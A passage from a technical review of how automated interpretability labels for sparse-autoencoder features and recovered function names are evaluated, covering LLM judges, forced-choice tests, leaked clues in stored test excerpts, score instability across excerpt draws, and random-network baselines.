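Suppose all eight excerpts are legal citations. A strict judge might give the label "legal text" a 3 for specificity, because the excerpts have more in common than that. The filter would then reject the label, which is the right decision for the feature in the running example. But another feature might be active on all legal text and just happen to be strongest on citations. The judge could see the same eight excerpts for that feature, and the filter would then reject the correct label.

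Telling a judge to prefer specific labels can also make it favour ones that are too narrow. If the eight strongest excerpts all cite the Supreme Court, "Supreme Court citations" could get a 5, because the judge doesn't see the weaker excerpts that cite other courts. The instruction therefore only changes which kind of error is more likely to pass.

After training the new model, the team uses the same judge with a different prompt to compare the model's labels with Neuronpedia's. The judge answers yes if the two labels mean the same, overlap strongly, or if one is a subset of the other, so "legal text" and "legal citations" would count as agreeing. The best version of the model agreed with Neuronpedia on 56.1% of the 1,000 features in one test set, where the filter had given the reference labels top grades. Some of those agreements may be between labels of very different breadth. For example,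 the model labelled one feature "forever", the word on which it is most active, while Neuronpedia's label is about lasting and eternal states in general.

### Combining a grade with measurements

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge for only part of the evaluation. Its agent, DAFI, describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and how the two are related. For example, if a feature is active on words about cats and makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely", the relation is a shift from cats to affectionate language.

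It would be hard to measure whether such a relation makes sense, so a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grades it from 1 to 5 from the activating excerpts and the measured changes in the output. A grade of at least 4 passes. The same model also writes the descriptions and can revise them over ten rounds, with the grades as feedback. Magin and colleagues would expect gaming in this kind of situation.

Two checks suggest that the grades are still informative. Two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the judge's grades, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol regraded the final descriptions for a larger set of features and reached the same pass-or-fail decision in 80.4% of cases, so about one decision in five depends on the choice of judge.

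For the output description, the judge only decides which tokens fit it. Liu and colleagues add up how much the feature promotes the matching tokens, subtract how much it suppresses other matching tokens, and divide by the total promotion. Suppose the total promotion is 10, of which "cute" and "lovely" account for 7, and the feature suppresses "fierce" by 4. "Affectionate words" would score 0.7. "Words for describing animals" would also cover "fierce" and score only 0.3, below the pass mark of 0.5. A broad description loses points only if it covers tokens that the feature suppresses, so one that covers many unaffected tokens could still score well.

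The input description is scored on example texts instead of getting an overall grade. A language model writes texts that fit the description and near misses that fall just outside it. The score is the harmonic mean, as in F1, of $A$, the share of fitting texts that activate the feature, and $B$, the share of near misses that don't. A description passes only if $A$ and $B$ are both at least 0.8. In the running example, if a quarter of the texts written for "legal text" contained a citation and none of the near misses did, $A$ would be 0.25 and $B$ would be 1, for a score of 0.40. "Supreme Court citations" would have an $A$ of 1, but if half of its near misses cited other courts, $B$ would be 0.5 and the score 0.67. Both labels would fail, while "legal citations" could pass with a perfect score.

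DAFI's descriptions scored 91.4% on this test, compared with 78.3% for those of an earlier agent, SAGE. But the cut-off for counting a feature as active depends on the description being tested, so two labels for the same feature may not be scored by exactly the same standard.

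## Picking the right item from among similar ones

A judge that sees only one function can't tell whether `handle_options` is precise or vague, because that depends on what else the program contains. In a choice test, the reader (a person or a language model) instead sees several similar functions and has to pick the one that a given name belongs to. This is easy if `handle_options` fits only one of them, but if it fits 20, the reader has to guess and is right about 5% of the time.

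### Recognising a function's name

Magin and colleagues object that readability ratings are easy to game. They propose a choice test that runs in the opposite direction, in which the reader gets a function's code and picks its name from a list.

Their example is a function called `getLength`, which returns the length stored in an object. After compilation, a standard decompiler might print its body as `return *(param1 + 8)`, which means "return whatever is stored eight bytes after this address". A better tool might print `return self._field8`, and a better one still `return self._length`. Three copies of a language model each receive one version and choose the function's most likely name from `getLength`, `getArea`, `getWidth` and `setLength`.

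Each version returns a value and changes nothing, so a careful reader can always rule out `setLength`. With either of the first two outputs, the other three names remain about equally plausible, so the reader would be right a third of the time. The reader can identify the right name only from `self._length`.

The test scores the analysis tool, not the name. The correct answer is the developer's own name, `getLength`, so accuracy measures how well each tool's output helps a reader identify that name. To score proposed names, researchers would have to keep the code fixed, vary the name, and ask which of several functions it belongs to.

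Accuracy alone means little here because some questions are much easier than others, so Magin and colleagues require a comparison with a baseline tool. If the wrong answers are too easy to rule out, the baseline also does well and the new tool shows little improvement. An evaluator could still search for wrong answers that confuse only the baseline. Magin and colleagues accept this because the result would still be informative about the new tool, but the size of the improvement would not apply to ordinary questions.

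They also require each wrong answer to be the right answer to another question in the test, so that a name's style doesn't give it away. They don't allow a language model to invent wrong answers, since it could hide a marker in them that only one tool's output reveals. The difficulty then depends on where the wrong answers come from. `createWebView` is easy to pick over `mFQeVfxtP`, but real names from the same programs are harder to rule out. In Objective-C, a language used for Apple software, a name shows how many inputs the function takes, so a reader could still eliminate many real names by counting inputs. Magin and colleagues therefore drew wrong answers from functions with the same number of inputs.

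The evaluation used 4,503 functions from ten popular Objective-C libraries. It compared Ghidra's default analysis with a new tool that added support for Objective-C, such as working out which function a call refers to and reconstructing object layouts. Two open models answered 10,000 questions with seven options each, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Model | Default analysis | Analysis with Objective-C support |
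|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (685 billion parameters) | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| Devstral (24 billion parameters) | 56.6% | 75.7% |

The improvement is large for both models, so the new tool clearly helps a reader find the name, but it is less clear that it helps the reader understand the code. If the tool recovers a field called `_length`, a model can match the word to `getLength` without following what the function does. DeepSeek also scored 77.5% with the default analysis, which suggests that many questions were easy, and randomly drawn names would seldom be as similar as `getLength` and `getWidth`. Magin and colleagues call the study a pilot and don't claim that the ten libraries are representative.

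### Finding the source among thousands of functions

Retrieval is a choice test with very many options. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling is a Necessity*, tested ReSource, which uses a language model to rewrite decompiled code so that it resembles the original source. They then searched 10,853 functions for the original source of the rewritten code, ranking the candidates by embedding similarity.

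Before the search, Zhou and colleagues deleted the comments and replaced the function names with `FUNC`, because a correctly recovered name could have revealed the right source. The table shows how often the right source came first or in the top five, averaged over three optimisation levels and four kinds of obfuscation (deliberate scrambling to make a program hard to read). The last column is a separate measure of how closely the recovered function names, types and parameters matched the originals.

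| System | First | Top five | Similarity of names, types and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSource | 68% | 83% | 0.71 |
| FidelityGPT | 62% | 77% | 0.69 |
| DeGPT | 50% | 65% | 0.64 |
| LLM4Decompile | 51% | 61% | 0.78 |

A random ranking would put the right source in the top five about once in 2,200 searches, so all four systems preserve much of what makes a function recognisable. The result doesn't measure the quality of their function names, because the search never used them. LLM4Decompile matched the original names, types and parameters most closely but had the lowest top-five rate. Variable names stayed in the code and may have helped the search, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure their effect separately.

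A researcher could test function names this way by searching the masked functions using only the proposed name. The name `get` would match thousands of them about equally well, so the right function would seldom rank near the top.

### A choice test for feature labels

The version for features described here is a worked proposal, not a published test. The reader gets one label and four sets of excerpts, one from the labelled feature and three from neighbouring features in the same SAE, and has to choose the set that the label describes. Each excerpt should activate its own feature and none of the other three, because an excerpt that activated several of them would belong in more than one set.

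Suppose the neighbours of the legal-citations feature are active on statutes, contracts and courtroom transcripts. If a label fits $m$ sets, including the right one, and the reader picks among them with equal probability, the expected score is $1/m$.

| Label | Sets it fits | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "legal citations" | Citations | 100% |
| "court cases" | Citations and transcripts | 50% |
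| "legal text" | All four | 25% |
| "recipes" | None | 25% |
| "contracts" | Contracts | 0% |
| "Supreme Court citations" | Half of the citations | Up to 100% |

The label "legal text" was right 98.5% of the time in a detection test with random inactive excerpts. When the reader has to pick the right item from among similar ones, it does no better than the label "recipes". Researchers could let the reader answer that several items match the label, or that none do, to distinguish a broad label from an irrelevant one.

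The narrow label scores well because some of the citations are from the Supreme Court and nothing in the other three sets is. Showing one excerpt per feature would make the test somewhat stricter. Half the time the citation would come from another court, and a reader who guessed in those cases would score 62.5% overall. But most readers would probably still choose the citation as the nearest match, so researchers need a separate measure of recall to catch narrow labels.

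A language model may not guess evenly. Given "legal text", it might pick the contracts every time because they look the most typical. The label would then score 100% for the contracts feature and 0% for the other three. Magin and colleagues' rule about wrong answers helps here. If all four features have the label "legal text" and each takes a turn as the right answer, a reader who always picks the contracts is right one time in four, so the average score is meaningful even when the score for a single feature isn't.

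### Published tests on features

In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, a reader uses a feature's label to pick out its effects from those of two random features. *SAEExplainer* reports results on this kind of test for two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The reader chose correctly 76% and 77% of the time with SAEExplainer's labels, compared with 69% in both layers with Neuronpedia's default labels and 33% expected from guessing. But random features are rarely similar, so even a broad label will usually fit only one of the three sets of effects.

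The closest published design to the proposal above is a "discrimination score" from McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. It compares the labelled feature with each of $k$ features that are often active on the same text:

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

Here $t^+$ is a text that activates the labelled feature but not the neighbour $g$, $t^-$ is a text that does the reverse, and $J$ is a language model's estimate, given the label, of how likely each text is to activate the labelled feature. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With the three legal neighbours, "court cases" would score 0.5 against the transcripts and 1 against the other two, for an average of 0.83. The same label scores 50% in the four-way choice, so McCann's version penalises a label less for failing against only one neighbour.

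McCann did not run the test with a language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a close equivalent, an AUROC for labels on excerpts that activate a feature with a similar direction.

McCann's evidence that such tests are necessary comes from labels that people wrote for 722 features of Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. These features have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other feature. The label "Plural nouns" applies to 101 features. A reader who knew a feature's label and guessed among the features that share it would pick the right one 33% of the time on average.

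This probably overstates the problem for a single SAE. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 locations in two models, and the same concept can reasonably appear in several layers. Many of the most common labels are also about singular and plural grammar, so the collection is not a random sample of features. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often, but hasn't tested this. The labels in the collection average three words, and longer ones may collide less.

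McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, a correction that takes less compute. "Plural nouns" would then lose 99% of its score. But an explainer could avoid the penalty by labeling one of the features "nouns in the plural", which would be no more informative.

*SAEExplainer* compares labels by meaning, so rewording does less to make similar labels count as different. For 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B, it measures how often features with very different directions have similar labels. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels written by Claude and 3.7% for *SAEExplainer*'s own. The test doesn't involve a reader choosing between items, and it doesn't check the labels against the features, so a set of unrelated random phrases would score very well.

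Its examples of features with similar directions would make better multiple-choice questions. Judging by the labels, one feature responds mainly to "has" and another to "have" and "had". Neuronpedia labels the second feature as instances of "have" in various forms, which fits both features. *SAEExplainer*'s label specifically mentions "have" and "had", so a careful reader could tell which feature it belongs to.

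*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tried to separate five coffee-related features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, the researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit its label, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". They measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. The intended feature was the most active for only two of the five lists, compared with one expected by chance. The researchers conclude that labels are unsuitable for telling these features apart.

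Five features are too few to support a general conclusion, and isolated words were a poor test for at least one of them because it depends on context. That feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was active in "cup of coffee" and "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Its label is still wrong, but a test with full sentences might have distinguished it from the other four.

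A forced-choice test can also compare images instead of features. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra receives an explanation of a visual feature and predicts which of two images activates the feature more strongly. The test uses 1,000 features for each set-up and five pairs of images per feature. A broad explanation can be enough to answer correctly unless the other image activates a similar feature.

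### How the candidates affect the result

A choice test is too easy if the wrong options are very different from the right one. If the three wrong options were features that responded to recipes, sports and computer code, the label "legal text" would score 100%. Tests of photo captions have the same problem. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) had people read a caption and choose between the image it described and a similar one. To find similar images, it paired each image with a close neighbour, ran an image-captioning model on both, and kept the 1,000 pairs out of 5,000 whose captions shared the most words. A similar test for features would use neighbouring features whose existing labels are hard to tell apart. Every explainer being compared would need to face the same options.

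Researchers also have to decide what makes two features neighbours. The two most common measures are similarity of direction and shared activity, and Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that these can disagree completely. Two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together in fixed proportion. A label might therefore pass a test against neighbours chosen by direction but fail one against neighbours chosen by shared activity. McCann guesses that labels would rank similarly either way, but nobody has checked.

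### Features that are nearly the same

If an SAE contains two near-copies of a feature, an accurate label fits both and scores 50% at best. The explainer then loses points for a fault in the SAE.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examined more than 600 SAEs and found that features with nearly the same direction are especially common among the most active ones. In one such pair in the same SAE, one feature is active on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Strengthening either one made the model more likely to write "aim" on a set of test prompts. An accurate label for their effect on the output might therefore fit both features, though a label for the inputs that activate them could distinguish the two.

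In about 15% of the pairs with similar directions, one feature is active almost only where the other is. Researchers would struggle to build a fair question for such a pair, because few excerpts activate the first feature but not the second.

To test whether the label or the SAE is at fault, a researcher could replace the label with ten other excerpts that activate the feature, then ask the reader to choose again. If the reader still can't find the right set, a better label would probably not help. *From Activation to Intervention* makes a similar comparison by testing both written explanations and explanations that consist of example images.

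### Labels that succeed for the wrong reason

A label can pass by naming one distinguishing detail, even one that may have little to do with the feature. "The abbreviation 'v.'" would pick out the legal citations from the statutes, contracts and transcripts if only the citations contained it. The label would also cover football fixtures, which don't activate the feature, but the test can't detect this error because no fixtures are among the options.

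A detail that distinguishes one item from similar ones can be false. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) describes a system that writes captions to set one kind of bird apart from another. Its caption for a photograph of a green kingfisher mentioned "red on its chest", but the bird in the photograph had none. An explainer trained to do well on choice tests could likewise add details that are untrue of the feature but even less true of its neighbours.

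Counting correct choices doesn't always penalise false details. *Evaluating Pragmatic Abilities of Image Captioners on A3DS* (2023) sorts the details in a caption into those true only of the target image, those true of both images, and those false of the target. Its basic measure of success requires just one detail that is true only of the target, even if the rest of the caption is wrong.

*Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023) deals with this by combining two scores to select a caption. One measures whether the caption is fluent and faithful to the image, and the other measures how likely a reader would be to pick that image from among ten similar ones. For a feature label, a detection test on representative text could replace the faithfulness score. The test would lower the score of the label "the abbreviation 'v.'" for wrongly covering the football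 fixtures, provided the sample contained enough of them.

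## What moves a score besides the label

The label "the abbreviation 'v.'" can pass a choice test because of the options the researcher happened to include. On the other tests, how the researcher cuts and marks the excerpts can reveal the answers, and a new sample of excerpts can produce a very different score. Some features are so easy to describe that even a network that has learned nothing yields labels that score well.

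### Clues in the test items

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests use excerpts of 17 tokens, and the software centres each active excerpt on the feature's strongest activation. Chen checked 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features and found the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of active excerpts. Fuzzing marks the tokens that activate the feature, so the ninth token is almost always marked in these excerpts. In inactive excerpts, the software marks random positions, but it resets its random number generator each time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in every inactive excerpt, and hardly ever on the ninth token.

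A scorer can therefore pass the test without a label. Answering yes when the ninth token is marked and no otherwise gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 1,001 stored runs. The language models that read the labels averaged 0.838 on the same runs.

The 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's current code and had to infer which version produced the runs. If the marks in inactive excerpts had instead fallen at truly random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear lead. Inactive excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and a second rule that only counts the marks, regardless of position, scores 0.969.

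Other pipelines have similar flaws in different places. Newer Neuronpedia runs for a Gemma model use 127-token excerpts in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552, but the counting rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models (from only 27 runs on 12 features). Delphi always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in an inactive excerpt, but only 4.3% of active excerpts have a mark there. A rule that answers yes when that token is unmarked scores 0.978. Chen also noticed that Delphi had already shown the explainer ten of the 50 active excerpts it used to test each label.

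SAEBench centres its excerpts too, but shows them without marks, so these rules have nothing to work with.

### How much the marks can reveal

Chen gives an upper limit for any rule that looks only at the marks:

$$\text{BA} \le \frac{1}{2}\,(1 + D), \qquad D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m |p_+(m) - p_-(m)|$$

Here $p_+(m)$ is the share of active excerpts with the pattern of marks $m$, and $p_-(m)$ is the share of inactive excerpts with it. The total variation distance $D$ is 0 if the two groups have the same mix of patterns and 1 if they share no patterns.

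Suppose the only thing that varies is the number of marks.

| | One mark | Two marks | Four marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active excerpts | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Inactive excerpts | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The differences are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, so $D$ is 0.7 and no such rule can score above 0.85. The best rule is to answer yes to one or two marks. It is right on 90% of the active excerpts and 80% of the inactive ones, which gives exactly 0.85.

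The formula also suggests a fix, which is to copy each inactive excerpt's marks from a randomly chosen active excerpt of the same length. $D$ is then 0 on average, and a rule that uses only the marks can do no better than guessing. Chen derived this method but did not build a test with it.

### Excerpts that are easy to tell apart

Simulation has no marks, but the position of the peak can still raise the score. On Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, predicting activity only on the centre token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

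The order of the excerpts in OpenAI's neuron data is another clue to the activations, because the files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting 1 on every token of those five and 0 on the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's published predictions average 0.160. GPT-4 was not given this order, so it could not have used it. The comparison is still a problem for simulation, because the higher-scoring predictions are constant across each excerpt and contain no information about which tokens within an excerpt activate the neuron.

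Chen separates the two kinds of skill by splitting the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat{s})}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{s\,\hat{s}}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

The first part comes from differences between tokens within an excerpt, and the second from differences between excerpts. $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the averages. $s$ is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between excerpts, and $\hat{s}$ is the same share for the predictions.

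A scorer that predicts one constant value per excerpt can reach at most $\sqrt{s}$. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, this maximum averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. A scorer could therefore beat GPT-4 if given only the neuron's overall activity on each excerpt, with no information about the tokens.

The split also affects how to interpret a comparison between scorers. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, on the same neurons and labels. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that gain came from differences between excerpts, and only 0.010 came from picking better tokens.

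### Do the clues change the results?

A clue in the data affects a score only if the scorer uses it. To test Jev without the position clue, Chen cut new 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position. On these excerpts, predicting activity at the centre gives a correlation of 0.003, and the best fixed position, picked afterwards, gives 0.015. Jev's scores of 0.331 with real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones come from these excerpts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019 on them, so its scores also depended on the labels.

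(Anyone who rebuilds a test this way has to feed the network the usual marker at the start of the text. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when it was there.)

Jev scored 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, compared with 0.331 on the new ones. The centre-token prediction scores higher than 0.478 on such stored excerpts. We can't attribute all of the difference between Jev's two scores to the position clue, because the new excerpts were also longer and included more random text.

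Raising every feature's score matters less than changing which features score best. Chen decided in advance to count the clue as harmful if Jev's scores on the stored excerpts had a higher rank correlation with the centre-token scores than with Jev's own scores on the new excerpts. Over 49 features, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.73 respectively, so the test did not show harm. This does not rule out harm, because when Chen tried the test on made-up rankings that mixed in the centre-token scores, it detected the problem only once those scores had a weight of 0.6.

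The language models that produced the stored fuzzing scores apparently didn't rely on the centre, though the evidence is limited. For the first 50 features, each model judged 16 excerpts on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The models accepted nine or ten of the 11 active excerpts without a mark in the centre, and rejected all five inactive ones that had one. They tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule also did well (rank correlation of about 0.3), so they may have responded to the number of marks.

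A rule that ignores the label can reach a stored fuzzing score, so the score's *level* is weak evidence about the label. But the published rankings of features might still be sound.

### A different draw of excerpts

Even a test without clues uses a sample of excerpts. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when researchers vary choices that should make little difference. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with up to about 270 features in each experiment. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores, always with Gemini Flash as the scorer. Purity, which comes from FADE, measures whether strong activations are exclusive to the labelled concept.

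They varied one thing at a time:

- the corpus (a mixed collection called the Pile, cleaned web text, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the draw, with five random selections of ten excerpts from a feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each label

To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

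The between-feature variance measures how much features really differ, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes when the test is repeated. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which by convention counts as good, while anything below 0.5 counts as poor. An estimate can come out slightly negative, which means the test detected no stable differences between features.

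| What varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
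| Wording | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly changes its score, except in fuzzing, but changing the draw affects the score greatly. Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score overall, which is fair relative to the other scores, but its ICC across draws is still only 0.18 and 0.07.

The ICC is low when repeated scores of the same feature vary a lot or when different features score about the same. The second reason partly explains detection's low ICC across draws. With ten active and ten inactive excerpts, one answer changes the score by 0.05, and scores typically varied between features by about that much, so the test was too coarse to distinguish most features.

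Fuzzing has a similar problem. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 on Pythia, where guessing gives 0.5, so there was little signal to measure reliably. Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 with their version of the test. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their version as working on tokens within active excerpts, which resembles the early EleutherAI version that scorers failed completely. Fuzzing may therefore be unreliable in this harder version but less so in the usual one.

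Low corpus values are also harder to interpret than low draw values, because the right score for an assembly-code feature may be different on Wikipedia. But scores were unstable even between the Pile and cleaned web text, which are fairly similar.

### What varied between the draws

The averages in this experiment show something odd. These are the average simulation scores for the five draws.

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
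|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The average over 150 or more features changes by more than 0.5 from one draw of excerpts to the next, and in almost the same way for two unrelated models. The purity averages do this too. If the excerpts were drawn independently for each feature, these averages would barely change. Each draw probably used one random seed for all features and so picked excerpts of the same ranks for every feature, much like the reset Chen found in Neuronpedia's software. If so, part of the instability comes from this particular set-up.

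A shift that all features share lowers the ICC the paper used for draws, but it doesn't change which features rank highest. Van der Ben and colleagues checked the rankings by comparing the ten best features from each pair of draws. Two random sets of ten from about 240 features would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, the top tens from different draws overlapped no more than that. For paraphrases on Pythia, they shared about seven out of ten. So the rankings were unstable across draws, whatever caused the swings in the average.

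This matters most to someone who uses scores to choose features, such as the ten best-labelled ones for closer study. Comparing two SAEs is safer, because averaging over many features removes much of the noise, and testing both on the same draw should remove most of the shared shift. Comparing averages from two papers is much less safe. In the paper's breakdown of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores, the draw accounts for 50% (59% in the main text), the corpus for 38%, and the type of SAE for 2%. The comparison included only three types of SAE, which may have been about equally good.

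The corpus also affects which features researchers can score. Of the Pythia features, 258 were active at least once on the Pile, 215 on Wikipedia, and 190 on all four corpora. Average scores on the Pile and Wikipedia therefore cover different sets of features, just as average scores at different optimisation levels cover different sets of functions.

### Similar labels with different scores

Checking whether the explainer writes much the same label each time doesn't show whether the score is stable. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, with an average cosine similarity of 0.964. Yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Because the labels were almost identical, the variation in simulation scores must have come mainly from the test excerpts.

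On average, too, labels from different draws were more alike (0.892 on Pythia) than labels from different explainers (0.853), but scores were far less stable across draws than across explainers.

Cosine similarity can also make labels look more alike than they are. For one Apertus feature, the labels from the four corpora were about titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly code. Van der Ben and colleagues say that these share no obvious concept, but the average similarity between the labels was 0.814. With this embedding model, two labels can therefore score above 0.8 without having similar meanings.

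### Networks that have learned nothing

A stable score from a test without clues can still mislead people about what it measures. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then labelled and scored 100 features per SAE in the usual way.

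There were three kinds of random copy. The first was the model before any training. The second had all its trained weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was made the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a further control, the trained model was given a new random vector every time a token occurred, so a repeated token never had the same vector twice.

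In many settings, the fuzzing and detection curves for the random networks were close to those for the trained network. The curves overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. The control with inconsistent tokens scored near chance.

The control suggests that this happens because a random network scrambles the same token in a similar way each time, so an SAE can still find a direction for a particular word. For example, one feature from an untrained network is active on the word "papers". Its label describes that word and is easy for a scorer to apply, so the label and its score are both correct.

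Heap and colleagues looked for a difference the scores had missed by measuring how a feature's activity is spread over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is token $i$'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest excerpts. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) The "papers" feature has an entropy $H$ of 0 if all its activity is on one token. A feature that is equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2. The legal-citations feature would have a much higher value, because citations contain many different names.

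Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where features with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had labels that predicted them well. Entropy is a crude measure of how abstract a feature is, as the paper acknowledges, but it showed a difference between the models that was not visible in the average scores.

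Given this result, a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. But the result doesn't show that the labels are wrong, or that SAEs on trained networks find nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the latter conclusion.

Some labels from the random networks were poor, though. One feature was active on the letters "lat" in words such as "latimes" and "Dovlatov". The explainer's label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which covers much of English. A few labels like this can easily go unnoticed in an average over 100 features.

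Other studies with random baselines found similar results. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B had only slightly higher label scores than SAEs on a random one, but did much better at sparse probing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a trained language model but kept the SAE's directions near their random starting values. Those SAEs had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

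*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores for SAE features from a randomly initialised GPT-2. Those features did not recur when the SAE was retrained with a different random seed, so recurrence may be a useful second check.

A stricter search for features does distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applied its own method, which doesn't use SAEs, to three models and to random versions of them. Its unsupervised search found only one feature in the random versions, and that feature was active on unrelated tokens such as "itched" and "EqualTo". So random networks look interpretable when single-word features are enough to score well, but not under every method.

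### Checks to run alongside a score

Shuffled labels show what score a wrong label would get, just as Koller and Schmidt's randomly paired names show what cosine similarity a wrong name would get. Including shuffled labels in any study should take little extra work, since the test excerpts already exist.

Shuffled labels can't show whether the scorer could have answered correctly without a label. Suppose a legal-citations feature gets the label "recipes". A scorer that follows instructions will answer no to every excerpt and get a balanced accuracy of 0.5, even if the citations stood out so clearly that it could have guessed the answers with no label.

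In Chen's example, a small model trained on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts scored 0.526 on new features when given their labels. The same kind of model trained without any labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Shuffling the labels cut the first model's score to 31% of its original value, which would look reassuring without that comparison. On the excerpts with random peak positions, the model with labels scored 0.193.

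Research on explanations of text classifiers has run into the same difficulty. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models predicted a classifier's decisions. When classification was easy, adding an explanation to the class names changed their predictions little. Their accuracy was therefore poor evidence of the explanations' quality, though the models may still have used them.

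A feature test should therefore also include a run with no label and the best rule that ignores both the label and the text. Chen recommends counting a score as evidence for a label only if it beats every such rule on the same items and falls to their level or below when the labels are shuffled. In function naming, the baseline that predicts common words without using the code serves a similar purpose.

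Repeated draws show how much of a score is luck. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest running the whole test several times with new excerpts, and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. Averaging the runs also helps. If the draws are independent, the reliability of an average over $m$ of them is

$$\frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

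For detection on Pythia, where the ICC across draws was 0.18, five draws would raise the reliability to about 0.52. Reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. Using more excerpts in each run should have a similar effect. For simulation and purity, the estimated ICC was zero or below, so by the formula, more draws would not help, and the test itself would have to change.

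Function-naming tests have less of this problem because their items are fixed. Koller and Schmidt decompiled their 60 stripped binaries twice and got identical code for all 1,884 functions. In these tests, the model's answer and the choice of programs vary.

Koller and Schmidt's paired comparison across optimisation levels is the most useful method to borrow for comparing two explainers. Both explainers should label the same features, and the scorer should test both labels on the same excerpts. An unusually easy sample then raises both scores, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score.

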